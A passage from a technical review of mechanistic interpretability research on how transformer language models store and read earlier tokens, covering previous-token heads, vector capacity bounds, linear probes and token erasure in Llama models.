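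The causal mask provides a second source of information about position. Some early heads attend roughly evenly to all tokens up to the current position. At position $t$, such a head averages over $t$ vectors, so the first token's share is about $1/t$ and shrinks as the text goes on. This adds a new position signal to the residual stream. Feeding in 1,024 copies of the same token isolates the signal, because the vectors can then differ only because of position. The signal traces a different helix from the one traced by the original position vectors, but in nearly the same three-dimensional subspace.

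The early previous-token heads, such as L2H2 and L3H3, use this signal to give higher attention scores to later positions. The mask removes every token after the current one, and the heads also lower the score of any token that matches the current one, so the highest remaining score is at $t-1$. This method fails when the same token occurs twice in a row, because the head then lowers the previous token's score too. It is also imprecise. In both heads, the offset with the second most attention gets about a third as much as the previous position. A rise of about 1.1 in the score per position would produce that ratio, since $e^{-1.1}\approx 0.33$.

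L4H11 is far more precise. The offset with the second-most attention gets about 1% as much as the previous position, and the head's scores peak at $t-1$ even before the mask applies. L4H11 also depends much less on the position signal. Averaging that signal over groups of ten just before L2H2 badly damages L2H2's pattern, while doing the same just before L4H11 does little harm. But stopping every fifth position from attending to the one before it in layers 0 to 3 disturbs L4H11 at those positions. The head seems to combine the outputs of at least six earlier, less precise heads, presumably by matching the information about the preceding token at $t$ with the vector at $t-1$. If so, GPT-2 Small copies the preceding token in stages, first roughly and then cleanly in its fifth layer.

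A bidirectional model has no mask and can't use this method. Most recent left-to-right models don't need it, because they use rotary encoding. This method rotates pairs of entries in the query and key vectors (the vectors that a head compares to obtain its scores) by an angle proportional to position. The score then depends directly on the distance $\tau$ between the two positions. For a pair that turns by one radian per token, a suitable choice of weights makes its contribution to the score proportional to

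$$\cos(\tau-1)$$

which is 1 for the previous token and 0.54 for both the current one and the one two back. But it is also 0.96 for the token seven back, because the pair has by then almost completed a full turn. To rule out that token, the head has to combine pairs that turn at different rates. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, describes a similar division in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: the fast pairs tell neighbours apart, and the slow ones tell regions of the document apart.

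Bushnaq and colleagues traced this mechanism in the weights of their small model. They split each weight matrix into simple parts and found a query part active on 96.7% of tokens and a key part active on 99.8%. Parts that are nearly always active can't select by content, and the interaction between these two depends strongly on distance and is highest at short range. Both parts span several heads. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had it, while removing other query parts made hardly any difference.

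Many models may have near-perfect previous-token heads, but only a few each. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports exactly one head that is extremely selective for the previous token in each of three small models: L3H2 in Pythia 160M, L5H2 in Pythia 410M and L6H9 in a model with 124 million parameters. Less selective heads are more numerous, and the paper classifies 25 of the 80 top-ranked heads in Pythia 410M as previous-token heads. In GPT-2 Small, 69 of the 144 heads on average attend more to the previous position than to any other single offset.

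### How much attention stays nearby

If early layers gather information from the tokens around a position, their attention should fall mostly on close neighbours. Lad and colleagues measured this on text from the Pile in 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For every layer, they averaged the attention from each token to the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens. They also plotted the total attention to the last five positions for three of the families. Attention is strongly concentrated on nearby tokens in early layers and becomes less local with depth. Information copied early is also the most useful, because every later head and MLP can build on it.

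Oskin measured where attention goes in a larger model, Mistral-7B, and gives exact figures, though the pattern is less clear. The measurements cover all 1,024 heads on passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60% of the attention goes to what Oskin calls sinks, mostly the start marker and other tokens near the beginning. A head's weights must sum to one, so when there is nothing to copy, the weight has to go somewhere harmless. The next table gives shares of the other 40%. The last column, which divides each share by the number of positions in the band, is not in the paper.

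| Tokens back | Share of non-sink attention | Average per position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 2–8 | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| 9–16 | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| 17–64 | 12.7% | 0.3% |

The previous token gets about three times as much attention as each of the seven tokens before it, and about ten times as much as each of the eight before those. If readability followed attention, a probe would read the token at −1 much more accurately than the one at −2, and accuracy would fall more gradually from there. But attention is only a rough guide, because the OV matrix also determines how much of a token's information reaches the current position.

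Few of these heads specialize. The previous token is the largest destination for 214 of them, but the median head gives its largest destination only 23% of its non-sink attention. Oskin classifies only one head in the model as nearly pure. Much of the information from nearby positions in Mistral-7B must therefore arrive mixed together, and the order of the tokens has to come from differences between heads.

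The two studies seem to disagree about whether attention becomes less local with depth. Lad and colleagues found that it does, but in Oskin's count the share within 64 tokens stays between 48% and 57% in every group of layers. This may be partly because Oskin's comparison across layers groups everything within 64 tokens together, so it would not show a shift from the last eight tokens to the last fifty. The sinks may also contribute to the difference. They receive 84% of attention at layer 2 of Mistral-7B and 35–39% at layers 0 and 13. Lad and colleagues measured shares of total attention, so a layer with stronger sinks would look less local even if the rest of its attention were distributed in the same way.

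Oskin also tested what nearby attention is for. For each kind of attention, he turned the 16 heads that do most of it into a simple rule for guessing the next token, such as copying the token after the one the heads attend to. The rules for the current token, the previous token and the nearest band added almost nothing to a forecast based on word counts. He concludes that these heads gather material for later use rather than make predictions. In his account, the vectors that attention reads from a passage several thousand tokens back already contain the order of its tokens. That would explain why a model can read a distant passage in the right order even though only the slow pairs, which can't distinguish neighbouring tokens, still matter at that range.

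### Contributions from each token

The copying formula covers one head at a time. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, do the accounting for the whole network. They split the final hidden state into contributions from the individual input tokens, and the split is exact for nearly all current transformer designs. In general form,

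$$h_t = b_t + \sum_{j\le t} g_{t,j}$$

where $g_{t,j}$ is the contribution of the token at position $j$ and $b_t$ collects whatever belongs to no token.

An exact sum is possible despite the non-linear steps if one keeps the attention weights and normalization factors fixed at their values for this particular text and replaces each non-linear function in the MLPs with its tangent at the input it received. Only matrix multiplications and additions remain, and they turn a sum of embeddings into a sum of contributions. Oh and Schuler measure a token's importance by subtracting its contribution and recomputing the probability of the next word, without running the model again. By this measure, the models rely most on words that often occur together, then on grammatical dependencies and expressions that refer to the same thing.

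A sum of this kind is easy to misread, as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains for the more familiar sum over layers. Any network's output can be written as a sum over layers, even without a residual stream, by giving the last layer weight one and all the others weight zero. The sum doesn't predict the effect of adding a vector at one layer, because the added vector changes the output of every later layer.

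The same objection applies to a sum over tokens. Suppose an MLP unit outputs $\max(0,\,a+b-1.5)$, where $a$ is 1 if the preceding token is "New" and $b$ is 1 if the current token is "York". In "New York" the output is 0.5, which splits into 1 from "New", 1 from "York" and a constant of −1.5. Subtracting the contribution of "New" leaves −0.5, but the unit's real output without "New" is 0. In "Duke of York" the unit is inactive, so its slope is 0 and "York" contributes 0 instead of 1. The decomposition is exact for each text, but it doesn't assign a fixed vector to each token.

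A probe, however, applies one fixed map to all texts. It can recover an earlier token only if that token contributes a similar vector in most of the contexts where it occurs. The copy $c_u$ from a previous-token head in the first layer meets this condition almost perfectly. A contribution that has passed through several MLPs may be just as large, but if its direction depends on the neighbouring tokens, a linear probe may not recover the token from it.

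## How many tokens one vector could hold

An earlier token may be hard to read from a vector because the vector has no room for it, or because training did not reward keeping it. Distinguishing these cases requires an estimate of how many tokens a vector could hold.

Counting bits gives the most generous estimate. A hidden state in Llama-2-7b has 4,096 entries, which at 16 bits each makes 65,536 bits. Picking one token out of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so the vector has room for about 4,400 tokens. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give the general bound for $d$ entries of $b$ bits and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

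$$L \le \frac{d\,b}{\log_2 V}$$

In theory, a linear probe could almost reach this bound. Suppose the tokens are numbered from 1 to 32,000 and each entry holds one token's number. For an entry with value $x$, the probe can give token $v$ the score $vx-\tfrac12v^2$, which is highest at $v=x$, so it could read 4,096 tokens. But any error larger than half a unit produces the wrong token, and every head and MLP keeps adding to the residual stream. Normalization would also break the code, because it multiplies the entries by a factor that varies from text to text while the probe's constants stay the same. To work in a real network, a linear readout needs each token spread over many entries so that errors average out, and this loses most of the capacity.

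### Reading one copy among many

Suppose that each token $v$ has a random unit vector $e_v$ in $d$ dimensions, and that the hidden state is a sum of $k$ of them, each turned by a rotation $R_i$ that belongs to its offset:

$$h=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}R_i\,e_{x_{t-i}}$$

The rotations preserve the order of the tokens, which a plain sum would lose. To read the token at offset $-j$, a linear probe gives each candidate $v$ the score $(R_je_v)\cdot h$. The correct token scores 1, plus or minus its chance overlaps with the other copies, while a wrong token's score comes only from chance overlaps.

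Two random unit vectors overlap by zero on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. Since $k$ such overlaps partly cancel, the standard deviation of a wrong token's score is $\sqrt{k/d}$. The largest of $V$ normally distributed scores lies about $\sqrt{2\ln V}$ standard deviations above the mean, so the best wrong token scores roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac kd}\,\sqrt{2\ln V}$$

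This stays below 1 as long as

$$k<\frac{d}{2\ln V}$$

The limit is about 197 tokens for Llama-2-7b and 174 for Llama-3-8b, whose vocabulary is four times as large. For BERT-Base, with 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 30,000, it is 37.

A single attention head in Llama-2-7b writes to only 128 dimensions, which is enough to identify one token. With $k=1$ and $d=128$, the correct token scores 1 and the best wrong token scores about 0.40. By the same rule, the best wrong token scores as high as the correct ones when the head writes about six tokens. In GPT-2 Small, where a head has 64 dimensions, this happens at about three tokens.

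The limit can also be expressed as a share of the vector's squared length. A copy is readable if its share is more than $2\ln V/d$, which is 0.5% in Llama-2-7b and 2.7% in BERT-Base. This form allows for copies of unequal strength and for other content in the hidden state. The other content matters only through its length, provided that its direction is unrelated to the copies.

### How accuracy falls as the vector fills

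Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, worked out what happens on either side of the limit. In the networks they studied, each step multiplies the state by a fixed orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths as a rotation does, and adds the random vector of a new symbol. The matrix has therefore acted $K$ times on a symbol from $K$ steps ago, which gives each offset its own rotation. For many stored symbols, the probability of reading one correctly is

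$$p=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-h^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\big[\Phi(h+s)\big]^{V-1}dh,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac dk}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bracket is the probability that every wrong symbol scores lower than the correct one. Frady and colleagues found that simulations of several coding schemes matched this formula closely. For the dimensions and vocabulary of Llama-2-7b, it gives the following accuracies.

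| Tokens stored | Share read correctly |
|---|---|
| 50 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 98.5% |
| 200 | 65% |
| 400 | 19% |
| 800 | 4% |

Accuracy declines gradually with the number of tokens, and the limit of 197 falls in the middle of that decline. Accuracy stays at or above 99% up to about 95 tokens. At 800 tokens, the probe is still right more than a thousand times as often as it would be by chance.

Frady and colleagues found that this readout can recover at most about 0.4 bits per neuron for an alphabet of 27 symbols, and slightly over 0.5 for very large alphabets. Half a bit per neuron would be 2,048 bits in Llama-2-7b, about 3% of the raw storage. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021), a review of this family of codes, reports that later work raised the figure to as much as 1.4 bits. A trained probe could also correct for correlations among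 the copies, but Frady and colleagues found this correction most useful when the number of stored symbols times the alphabet size is no larger than the number of neurons. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, even one stored token exceeds that limit.

All these figures assume that the copies are equally strong, in which case the oldest symbol is as easy to read as the newest. Frady and colleagues also analysed networks that shrink the old state by a factor $\lambda$ at each step, so that they can take in an endless stream. There the sensitivity $s$ for a symbol $K$ steps back is

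$$s(K)=\lambda^K\sqrt{d\,(1-\lambda^2)}$$

With $\lambda=0.6$ and the dimensions of Llama-2-7b, a linear readout would recover the token four steps back with 99% accuracy, the token five steps back with 44%, and the token six steps back with about 5%. A chain of previous-token heads like L1H1 could weaken copies at about this rate. With the best choice of $\lambda$, about 0.993, the limit is $d/(2e\ln V)$, or about 73 tokens. Accuracy can therefore drop sharply after a few tokens even when the vector has room for many more, because of how strongly the heads copy each token.

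### Stricter guarantees and less random vectors

The rule of thumb concerns one typical token. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, derives a condition for reading all of them at once. Let $m$ be the number of features that could be present, each with its own random direction, and let $k$ of them be active. Without noise, every score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

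$$d\ge\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

If each combination of a token and an offset counts as a feature, then $m=kV$. We allow an error of one half, the most that still separates present tokens from absent ones. With 99% probability, Llama-2-7b then has enough dimensions for about 27 tokens and BERT-Base has enough for 5. These numbers are low partly because the proof uses a conservative bound and requires every score to stay within the allowed error.

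Vompa's guarantee covers a typical draw of random directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, require a linear readout that works for every possible combination of $k$ features. They prove that the number of dimensions must then grow almost with the square of $k$:

$$d=\Omega_\varepsilon\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac mk\right)$$

Random directions would meet this stricter requirement only up to about five tokens in 4,096 dimensions. Five offsets and 32,000 possible tokens make 160,000 directions, and the closest two overlap by about 0.11. If every overlap were that large, the correct token's score could fall to 0.57 while a wrong token's score rose to 0.54. With six tokens, a wrong token could score higher than the correct one.

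The requirement is stricter than necessary for real text, because it includes combinations that no text can contain, such as two different tokens at the same offset. A model could exploit this by giving each offset a separate subspace, so that copies at different offsets would not interfere. In 4,096 dimensions, 32 subspaces of 128 dimensions each would make 32 offsets readable in every text. Training could therefore exceed the estimates for random vectors.

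Trained models depart from the random picture in ways that both help and hurt:

- Related tokens, such as "dog" and "Dog", tend to have similar embeddings, so the strongest wrong candidate may be much closer than a random one.
- Language is predictable, which shortens the list of candidates. If context left only 1,000 plausible tokens, the limit for Llama-2-7b would rise from 197 to about 296.
- Things that often occur together can share directions. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may reinforce each other in ordinary text but make "Christmas in July" harder to decode.
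- A head's low-rank OV matrix is no rotation of the whole stream, and it may stretch some directions much more than others.

Normalization would ruin the numbering code, but it does little harm here. Vompa observes that rescaling the vector multiplies the correct score and the interference by the same factor.

### When the whole model does the decoding

A nonlinear decoder can read more from the same vector. One method finds the strongest copy, subtracts it, and searches what is left. In the example with $\lambda=0.6$, removing the five strongest copies would leave the token five steps back as the strongest. In the setting of Garg and colleagues, classical results show that nonlinear decoding can recover every combination of $k$ features exactly with a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(m/k)$, which no longer grows with the square of $k$.

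Kuratov and colleagues measured how much text a language model can extract from one vector. They placed a separate vector in front of each text and trained it for up to 5,000 steps to make the frozen model predict that text. They counted a length as successful if the model got at least 99% of the tokens right. For the books, they used 50 texts per length. The table lists the longest successful texts for four of their models.

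| Model | Vector entries | Tokens of book text | Tokens of random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 |

Some of these tokens need no storage because the model can guess them from the preceding text. Subtracting the tokens Llama-3.1-8B predicted correctly without the vector leaves an average gain of 1,094 tokens for books and 623 for random words. These are 28% and 16% of the raw bound for its vocabulary. The model did equally well on fan fiction published after its release, so memorization doesn't explain the result.

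How many tokens a vector can hold depends on the decoder as well as the vector. Five Transformers, each with about a billion parameters and vectors of 2,048 entries, had limits for book text ranging from 128 to 512 tokens. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a follow-up that adds tokens one by one and requires perfect reconstruction, also concludes that the frozen model limits the capacity.

Kuratov and colleagues also gave the model the correct preceding tokens at every step, so the vector had to supply only the next token. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed this help by having the model produce the whole text in a single pass. They fed it one trained vector followed by many copies of a second. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 724 tokens of natural text this way and 512 of random words. With copies of just one vector,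 a smaller Llama model failed even on two-token texts. Long reconstructions therefore don't depend on feeding the text back in, but they still use every layer of the model.

A linear probe would probably recover very little from such vectors. When Kuratov and colleagues optimized a vector for the same text from different random starts, the results were often about as dissimilar as vectors for different texts. Mixtures of two successful vectors produced errors. These vectors therefore seem to lack the consistent trace of each token that a probe relies on. They also come from a search for a vector that works, whereas a model produces hidden states in the course of reading text. Nikolaou and colleagues and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* recover prompts by nonlinear inversion, but this is a different and weaker test of availability because it uses the hidden states at all positions.

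By the linear estimates, one vector has ample room for the tokens at the offsets researchers usually probe. The current token and the three before it make four, which is fewer than even the strict guarantee allows in BERT-Base. If a vector of that size held all 21 tokens from offset −10 to +10 at equal strength, a linear readout would still be right about 97% of the time. Other content could make a copy unreadable only by pushing it below the required share of the vector's length, and training determines both the strength of the copy and the amount of other content. A decline in readability over the first few offsets, or from one layer to the next, therefore has to come from which tokens the heads learn to copy strongly and which copies later layers learn to preserve, re-encode or remove.

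## What probes recover in left-to-right models

If one vector has room for dozens of tokens, only measurement can show which of them remain readable in a trained model. Feucht and colleagues made the most direct measurement by training probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, at each offset from −3 to +1. They published the accuracies as curves without a table of values, so the results show how accuracy changes across layers more reliably than they show exact accuracies.

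### Ordinary text

On the 273,000 unseen tokens from the Pile, the probes for the current and the preceding token gradually lose accuracy through the layers of Llama-2-7b, while the probe for the next token gains accuracy. The input embedding determines the current token, so accuracy for that token starts near 100% and can only fall. Information about the preceding token must first arrive through attention, so accuracy for that token has to rise above what can be predicted from the current token alone before it can fall.

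The opposite trends fit what Voita and colleagues found in smaller left-to-right models, where information about the input fades as the prediction forms. The trends don't show that the prediction displaces information about earlier tokens, and the estimates for random vectors suggest that Llama-2-7b has room for both.

A gradual decline in an average can also hide abrupt changes. If a third of all positions lost the preceding token completely, some as early as layer 5 and others as late as layer 15, and the rest kept it, the average would fall gradually by a third even though no single position changed gradually. Checking for this requires sorting the positions by the kind of token at each one.

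### The last token of a name

Feucht and colleagues expected the vector at the end of a name to contain the rest of the name, so that a probe could read "Star" at "Wars". They tested this on CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of factual prompts such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". They kept only the prompts that each model completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b.

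At the last token of the subject, probe accuracy for both the current token and the preceding ones drops sharply in the early layers, the opposite of what Feucht and colleagues expected. On their project page, they place the drop around layer 10 of 32. The other tokens in the prompts show no comparable drop. They call the effect token erasure.

CounterFact prompts are short and follow a few templates, so the comparison group is mostly common words that any probe has seen often. This could explain why names score lower overall, but not why their scores fall so steeply from one layer to the next. Feucht and colleagues repeated the test on Wikipedia text, using the language-processing library spaCy to mark named entities and leaving out dates and other numerical ones. They tested the probes on the last tokens of 36,723 names and found the same drop in both models.

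The same pattern appeared in words split into several tokens. Feucht and colleagues cut 500 Wikipedia articles, about 256,000 tokens in total, at white space and counted every piece of more than one token as a multi-token word. That gave 80,606 cases for Llama-2-7b. But cutting at white space leaves punctuation attached, so "silences," would count as a word that ends in a comma. This probably happened a lot, because 80,606 words of two or more tokens would take up at least 161,000 of the 256,000 tokens, which is hard to explain by rare words alone. The count for Llama-3-8b is even higher, at 91,935, although its vocabulary is four times as large and should leave fewer words to split. The curve for split words therefore probably mixes word endings with punctuation marks. The results for names are less affected by this problem.

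### Where in the name the drop occurs

If erasure were a general feature of unusual tokens, it should affect every token in a name. Feucht and colleagues therefore plotted the first, middle and last subject tokens separately. About 55% of the prompts begin with the subject, so the token before it is the start marker. Because probes recover this marker very easily, the researchers removed those cases from the plot for first tokens.

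They describe the outcome in two ways. In one passage, first and middle tokens show the same drop as last tokens, but less drastically. In a caption, and in their argument about training data, only last tokens show it. In both descriptions, the effect is strongest at the end of the name. They also report that probes at a subject's first token can still recover the preceding token, which lies outside the name.

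When a subject is a single token, that token is also the last of its name, but the tokens before it belong to the rest of the sentence. Probes at these subjects recover the preceding token at rates near 100%, even without the start markers, and more often than at tokens outside the subject. The templates probably help, since they put a small set of common words in front of the name. The drop reappears for subjects of two or three tokens. The preceding token therefore becomes hard to recover when it belongs to the same name as the current token, not simply when the current token ends a name.

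### Could the probes be at fault?

Names contain many rare pieces, but Feucht and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the effect arises because the probes saw too few of them in training. First, a shortage of name pieces should lower the probes' accuracy on first and middle tokens as much as on last ones. Second, sequences from the names were about as common in the training data as those from the surrounding text. When they removed the few surrounding sequences that occurred often, the effect remained.

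The first reason is weaker if first and middle tokens drop as well. A better argument is that the probes for all layers were trained on the same tokens. The probe for an early layer recovers the preceding piece of a name and the probe for a later layer doesn't, so the vectors must have changed between those layers.

What changed is less certain, and there are at least two possibilities besides deletion. One is that the last token of a name encodes the previous token along different directions from those used elsewhere. Each probe learns a single map from all kinds of text, where most positions are not the ends of names, so it would learn the common encoding and miss this one. A probe trained only on the ends of names could test this.

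The other possibility is that the probe for offset −1 can no longer predict one piece of a name from the next, because the current token becomes hard to read around layer 10. Conditional probing would show how much of the drop at −1 is due to this. Failed predictions of this kind can't explain the drop at offset 0.

An experiment without token probes supports the same conclusion as the curves for names. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) blocks attention from the surrounding context to a name and leaves all other attention in place. Later positions can still attend to the name directly, but the model often writes it with different tokens, for example adding Tolkien's initials where the text had only the surname. The vector at the name apparently identifies the person better than it records the spelling. Letting the context attend to the name in just one or two layers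 is enough to store the information the model needs to copy the name exactly.

For some prompt templates, the block also greatly reduced late layers' attention to the name, so the model may have failed because of that reduced attention rather than because the tokens were unavailable there. For three other templates, attention changed little or not at all.

### A score for erasure

Feucht and colleagues turned the pattern into a score that they could compute for any stretch of text. They number layers from 0 and compare the probes at layers 1 and 9, the second and the tenth. For the vector at position $t$, the drop at offset $i$ is

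$$\delta(t,i)=P_i^{(1)}(x_{t+i}\mid h_t^{(1)})-P_i^{(9)}(x_{t+i}\mid h_t^{(9)})$$

where $P$ is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct token. A sequence from position $p$ to position $q$, with $n=q-p+1$ tokens, gets the erasure score

$$\psi_{p,q}=\frac{\delta(q,0)+\sum_{t=p}^{q}\big[w(t,-1)\,\delta(t,-1)+w(t,-2)\,\delta(t,-2)\big]}{2n+1}$$

The weight $w$ is $1$ if the predicted token at $t+i$ lies inside the sequence and $-1$ if it comes before the start. A drop therefore raises the score if it occurs inside the sequence and lowers it if it occurs before its start. The final token's own drop counts once.

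For example, Llama-2-7b receives the last word of "flew to Hawaii" as two tokens, "Hawai" and "i". Scoring them as a unit requires five drops. The values in this example are invented.

| Vector at | Token to predict | Offset | Drop | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "i" | "i" | 0 | 0.80 | + |
| "i" | "Hawai" | −1 | 0.90 | + |
| "i" | "to" | −2 | 0.20 | − |
| "Hawai" | "to" | −1 | 0.10 | − |
| "Hawai" | "flew" | −2 | 0.05 | − |

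The sum is $0.8+0.9-0.2-0.1-0.05=1.35$, and dividing by 5 gives 0.27. The negative terms keep fragments from scoring well. Llama-2-7b splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". If "Cal" becomes unreadable at "g", this raises the score of the full word and lowers the score of the fragment "g" plus "ary".

A high score doesn't have to come from erasure, however. A drop can be negative, meaning that the later probe reads the token better than the earlier one, and outside the sequence a negative drop raises the score. Of the $2n$ terms that look backwards, exactly three fall outside a sequence of two or more tokens. If all the inside terms reached their maximum of 1 and nothing changed outside, the score would be

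$$\frac{2n-2}{2n+1}$$

The next table compares this ceiling with the five highest scores that Feucht and colleagues report for Llama-2-7b on the Pile.

| Sequence | Tokens | Score | Ceiling from erasure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lower case" | 3 | 0.736 | 0.571 |
| "storm" | 2 | 0.716 | 0.400 |
| "excursion" | 4 | 0.713 | 0.667 |
| 72 equals signs | 8 | 0.713 | 0.824 |
| "Mom" | 3 | 0.707 | 0.571 |

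Four of the five are above the ceiling, and so are the next five, which all have three tokens and score between 0.597 and 0.629. For "storm", the three outside probabilities must have risen by at least 1.58 in total, or about 0.53 each. For these words, the probes recover the tokens *before* the word far better at the tenth layer than at the second. These cases are extreme, and each occurs only two to four times in the sample. But they are evidence that earlier tokens are still becoming readable at some positions in the same layers where the pieces of a word become unreadable at others.

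### What the score finds

Feucht and colleagues divide a document by scoring every possible sequence and accepting sequences from highest score to lowest, skipping any that overlap with one already accepted. In a passage about Thelonious Monk, this method selected "dramatic" (with a score of 0.582), "twists" (0.555) and "low bass" (0.415). It also selected "together," with its comma, but with a score of only 0.028.

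Feucht and colleagues then collected all multi-token sequences that the method had selected more than once in 500 documents. On Wikipedia, Llama-2-7b yielded 1,808 sequences. About 31% were split words and 14% were named entities. The rest matched neither list, though some may still be units in a looser sense. Recall was only 1.6% for each category, which for split words means about 550 of some 35,000 distinct words. Recall is probably low partly because a sequence had to be selected more than once, and most rare words occur only once in a sample of this size. That can't be the only reason, because the researchers also note that many split words in their examples score low.

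Llama-3-8b did much worse by this standard. It yielded 892 sequences from the same number of Wikipedia articles, but only 5% were words or entities, and recall was around 0.1% or lower. Many of the sequences are longer phrases, such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". Feucht and colleagues suggest that a larger token vocabulary leaves fewer words to assemble from several tokens, so the implicit units shift towards phrases and pieces of code. That may be right for those examples, but in one biography of a swimmer, the top-scoring sequence for Llama-3-8b ran from a full stop through "After the Games she commented" to an opening quotation mark, which is not a word or a set phrase. The top sequence for Llama-2-7b in the same article was "Australian Institute".

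The choice of layer 9 for the comparison also mattered. When layer 5, 13, 17 or 21 replaced it, precision for words stayed between 31% and 33%, but recall fell to 0.2–0.3%. Since precision hardly changed, the other settings must have returned far fewer sequences, unless Feucht and colleagues ran them on less text.

The score misses nearly all words and names when used to detect them. This doesn't invalidate the averages over 5,063 prompts and 36,723 names, because an average can drop steeply even when individual positions vary a lot. But a word's low score doesn't show that the model fails to treat it as a unit. The tests cover only English text and two models of similar size from one family, and the names were ones that the models knew enough about to answer correctly. Results may differ for the names of invented towns or obscure people.

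### Newer models

No published study seems to train separate linear probes for individual positions more than three tokens back in left-to-right models. Recent studies with comparable probes target either the current token or, like *Where's the Plan?*, later tokens.

For the current token, Rizwan and colleagues found the mid-depth valley described earlier. They also tested each layer's sentence vectors on standard tasks such as classification and retrieval, and performance on several of these stagnated or fell over the same layers. At least by these tests, the model has not yet replaced the readable token with a good summary of the sentence at that depth.

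Feucht and colleagues found a gradual decline rather than this valley. Both results may be correct, because the two studies used different models and different kinds of linear probe.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) separates a word's identity from its grammatical form, such as plural or past tense. Identity is easy to read in the early layers and harder to read later, while grammatical form stays readable throughout. The study also compares probes on the full residual stream with probes on the output of attention heads. In the middle layers, probes recover word identity from the stream with an accuracy of roughly 0.6 to 0.9, but from the head outputs with only 0.2 to 0.4, averaged over BERT and several newer models. This gap suggests that the current word stays readable mainly because the stream carries it forward, and that heads do little to write it again. Information about an earlier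 token is not in the vector from the start and can enter it only through attention.

### Sixteen tokens and more from the last vector

At longer distances, the closest substitute for a probe is a non-linear decoder. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to turn the hidden state at the last token of a short Wikipedia passage into a series of artificial token embeddings. From these embeddings, a frozen language model generated an approximate reconstruction of the passage. The training set had 640,000 passages and the test set had 1,000.

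They scored the output with ROUGE-1, which measures how many tokens the original and the reconstruction share regardless of order, and ROUGE-2, which does the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens. The next table gives both scores for vectors from layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model decoded its own vectors.

| Model | Tokens in passage | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
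| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 128 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

A language model can produce a plausible Wikipedia sentence without any information about the passage, so Zhao and colleagues also trained a version in which every vector belonged to an unrelated passage. For 16 tokens, the score for the longest shared sequence fell from 0.474 to 0.076. Most of the recovered text must therefore come from the vector. A third version wrote the passage with its words in reverse order and still scored 0.410, so the result doesn't depend much on the decoder's tendency to write fluent text from left to right.

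These scores don't show which tokens the decoder recovered. If it always recovered only the last five, ROUGE-1 would halve each time the length doubled, but it falls much more slowly. Part of the difference is due to chance, because long passages share words like "the" with almost any text. ROUGE-2 is less affected because pairs of tokens match by chance less often. If the reconstructions are about the right length, ROUGE-2 implies about three correct pairs for 8 tokens and eight for 64. The decoder thus seems to recover somewhat more text from the vector when the passage is longer, but the share it recovers drops quickly.

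The decoder recovers the general topic of a passage best. It turned a list of 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards into a list of 14 submitted to the 80th. GPT-4.1-mini's average rating of how well the reconstruction kept the topic fell only from 0.93 for 8 tokens to 0.82 for 64, and it was still 0.68 for 256 tokens with the smaller model.

The effect of depth is harder to reconcile with the linear-probe results. In Llama-3.1-8B, 16-token recovery is best at layers 10 and 15, at 0.48, and declines to 0.40 by layer 30. A non-linear decoder therefore does best at about the depth where Feucht and colleagues' probes lose the pieces of names in the closely related Llama-3-8b. The two studies cover different positions, since Zhao and colleagues cut their passages at random points and many don't end with a name. Both results would still make sense if the information changes format. In that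 case, a decoder trained on English could spell out "northeastern" from a representation of the whole word, while a linear probe for "ort" or "he" would find neither.

The late decline isn't universal either. With the same decoder, recovery from Mistral-7B peaks at 0.55 at layer 15, but in Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, it rises from 0.45 at layer 4 to 0.64 at layer 26. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their figures are lower bounds, because doubling the training set to its final size still improved scores slightly. The Gemma result is at least a reason not to assume that the Llama curves for linear probes are typical of all left-to-right models.

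### Removing the distant text

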